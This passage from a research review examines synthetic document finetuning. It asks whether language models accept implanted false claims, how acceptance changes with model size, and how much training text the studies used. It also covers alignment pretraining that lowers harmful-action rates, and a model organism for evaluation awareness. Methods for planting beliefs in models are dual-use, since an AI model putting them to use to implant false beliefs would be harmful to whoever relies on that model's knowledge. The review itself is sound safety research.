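The same commenter says that developers do not need to deceive the model. They could tell it that the documents are synthetic stories meant to give it a good starting point, and the commenter doubts that this would make the training less effective. The post's author supports the idea. The experiments with warnings partly support the commenter's view, but the instruction to pretend did prevent acceptance in conversations. A label that led the model to treat the stories as parts to act out might therefore undo the training.

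Even a model that did discount fabricated documents might not reject the claim. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that the odds against a claim are a million to one, and that each document multiplies the odds in its favour by a factor r. After n documents,

final odds = prior odds × rⁿ

With r = 1.001 and 40,000 documents, the reader becomes practically certain of the claim. If the reader halves the weight of each document, so that r = 1.0005, the odds are almost 500 to 1 in favour. If the reader cuts the weight to a tenth, the odds are about 18,000 to 1 against. A reader who realised that all the documents came from one source would count them as a single report, and the odds would hardly move. Language models do not learn by this formula, but it shows why a small discount may not protect them from a large set of documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found only small differences between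 sources.

A model could reject fabricated material more easily if it weighed the evidence when answering instead of while learning. Slocum and colleagues tested this by showing an SDF-trained Qwen3-32B full accounts of the true and false versions and giving it more room to reason about which was more likely. The extra reasoning was again largely ineffective. Training models to question their own beliefs might change this, but the researchers think this may remain a niche skill that is of little use in most tasks and that training never develops much.

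### What happens as models get larger

The post's author accepts that the credibility result is relevant, but argues that it may not last. As models grow and their knowledge of the world becomes more tightly connected, they may come to represent synthetic documents the way current models represent egregiously false claims, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. The author adds that other text probably reinforces synthetic documents in pretraining less than it reinforces a popular science fiction novel, and Slocum and colleagues found that clear reinforcement is important.

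*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger) suggests that belief "could get harder to install" in more capable models, because they have stronger prior beliefs, better introspection and more capacity to notice that a claim conflicts with what they know. The paper tested models with 7 to 27 billion parameters and leaves this question to future work. It also suggests that training on more false claims might offset better introspection.

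The available measurements suggest that more capable models would not recognise and reject fabricated material. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Two of the claims were egregious, two were subtle and two were about events before the knowledge cutoff.

| Test | Change in acceptance as models get larger |
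|---|---|
| Open questions about the claim | Roughly flat, and already close to the maximum |
| Choosing between a true and a false answer | Rises |
| Choosing between full accounts of both versions | Rises |

The flat result is weak evidence because scores near the maximum have little room to rise, although they could have fallen. The two rising results are more informative. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data, which could outweigh any greater ability to spot a falsehood.

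They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable family they tested. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer training on plain documents, so they trained the models on invented conversations between a user and an assistant. Acceptance of the fabricated material was strong throughout the series and strongest in GPT-4.1 itself.

Some of the advantage of larger models may come from the researchers refining the method on Llama 3 70B, which had the highest acceptance of the open models. Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning mode off, sometimes scored about 20% lower on the two tests that involve a choice. Only two of the six claims were egregious, so an average over all six could partly hide a fall in acceptance of those two, which a better-informed model should reject first.

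One way to reconcile the two views is to separate a model's knowledge from its readiness to trust new text. A larger model knows more, so a claim about Roman concrete that is plausible to a small model may be implausible to a large one. Since a claim's plausibility before training predicts how well a model absorbs it, larger models should easily accept fewer falsehoods. But a hoax about an event that no other text describes would remain plausible to a model of any size. On this view, greater capability would protect a model mainly where it already had the facts, and the model would have to learn separately to distrust fabricated documents as such. The experiments on model size did not test this directly.

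### Comparing the amounts of training data

The post's author is also cautious about existing results because the studies used very different amounts of text. The figures given in the discussion are 11 billion tokens for alignment pretraining, 20 million for Slocum and colleagues, and about 2 million for Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The papers support the general point, but two of these figures need adjusting.

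| Study | Figure in the discussion | What the paper supports | Text behind each claim or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 11 billion | 11 billion in the whole collection, about 5.5 billion for any one model | About 2 million tokens |
| Slocum and colleagues | 20 million | 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each | 20 million tokens |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | About 2 million | 4,000 people with six questions each, or 24,000 pairs | One short definition, repeated |

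The 11 billion tokens include one set of documents about well-behaved systems and another about badly behaved ones, and no model in the main comparison trained on both. Each model received about 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and another 500 million in midtraining, a shorter final stage with higher-quality text. These tokens made up only about 1% of its training data, but they were about 275 times as much synthetic text as Slocum and colleagues used for a claim.

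The post author's estimate of 2 million tokens looks high for a single pass through the data. It implies more than 80 tokens for each question and answer, but a typical pair is as short as a question about what Cleopatra did and the answer "Queen". Repeated passes could bring the total closer to 2 million.

The totals also measure different things. Tice and colleagues wrote an average of 2,815 documents about good behaviour for each of their 2,671 scenarios, or about 2 million tokens per scenario. That is about a tenth of the text Llama received for each false claim. But all the scenarios support one broad message, that AI systems behave well, so the total across all scenarios better measures how much evidence the models had for that message.

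Synthetic text can also have nearly the same effect in much smaller amounts if it is added late in training. Tice and colleagues added only 500 million synthetic tokens to one version of a model, near the end of base-model training. This version was trained on a tenth as many synthetic documents as the version that had them throughout. After both had been trained as assistants, the version with late documents chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the other.

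These results show no sign of the backlash that the post predicts. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. But Tice and colleagues describe their models as well behind the frontier, and the post predicts trouble only in models with much greater situational awareness. The experiment also measured behaviour, so it cannot show whether the models accepted the documents as accurate reports.

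### Tests on more recent models

Researchers have since used synthetic documents on several newer and larger models, though seldom to measure belief in false claims.

| Work | Models | What the researchers wanted to instil |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the GPT-4.1 series | False claims about the world |
| Sutradhar and Roger | Open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters | Belief in false claims given in the prompt |
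| Højmark and Scheurer | gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Information for tests of model behaviour |

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes SDF on Qwen3.5-27B, with documents built from 11 key facts. The model is from a newer generation than those in other studies, which had already covered models of this size.

Højmark and Scheurer found that their models often didn't use implanted information in tasks. They attribute this to the test not prompting the models to recall the information, rather than to the models rejecting it. They suggest that the problem may be mostly poor generalisation in smaller models, in which case larger models would be more likely to apply what they had learned. In a comment on their post, another researcher reports that a team applied SDF to Nemotron 3 120B before the final assistant training, and that the resulting model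 acted on the implanted knowledge and kept its general abilities. Because this comment describes a paper that had not yet appeared, the result deserves less weight than the published experiments.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, on invented forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers in which Gemini shows certain good traits. The team then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated those traits. Training on the documents taught the model to name the traits much better than training on the conversations alone did. In early attempts, however, the model could list the traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

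The gap between recalling the material and acting on it resembles compartmenting, but problems with the training could be a simpler explanation. The team struggled with the documents for weeks, mostly because training on them damaged the model's general abilities. Many early documents also followed a stock plot in which someone criticises Gemini and then realises it was right, which the team thinks sent a muddled signal. Later versions, with more realistic documents and a different starting checkpoint, improved behaviour on most of the tests.

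The Gemini work is also a poor test of whether a model rejects falsehoods, because the developers were trying to make the documents' description of Gemini come true. An article saying that Gemini resists pressure from users becomes more accurate as training succeeds, but a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law stays false regardless of training. None of the studies here measured whether a leading commercial model released in 2026 accepts false claims about the world. The published tests of how acceptance of such claims changes with model size only go up to 72 billion parameters and the GPT-4.1 series.
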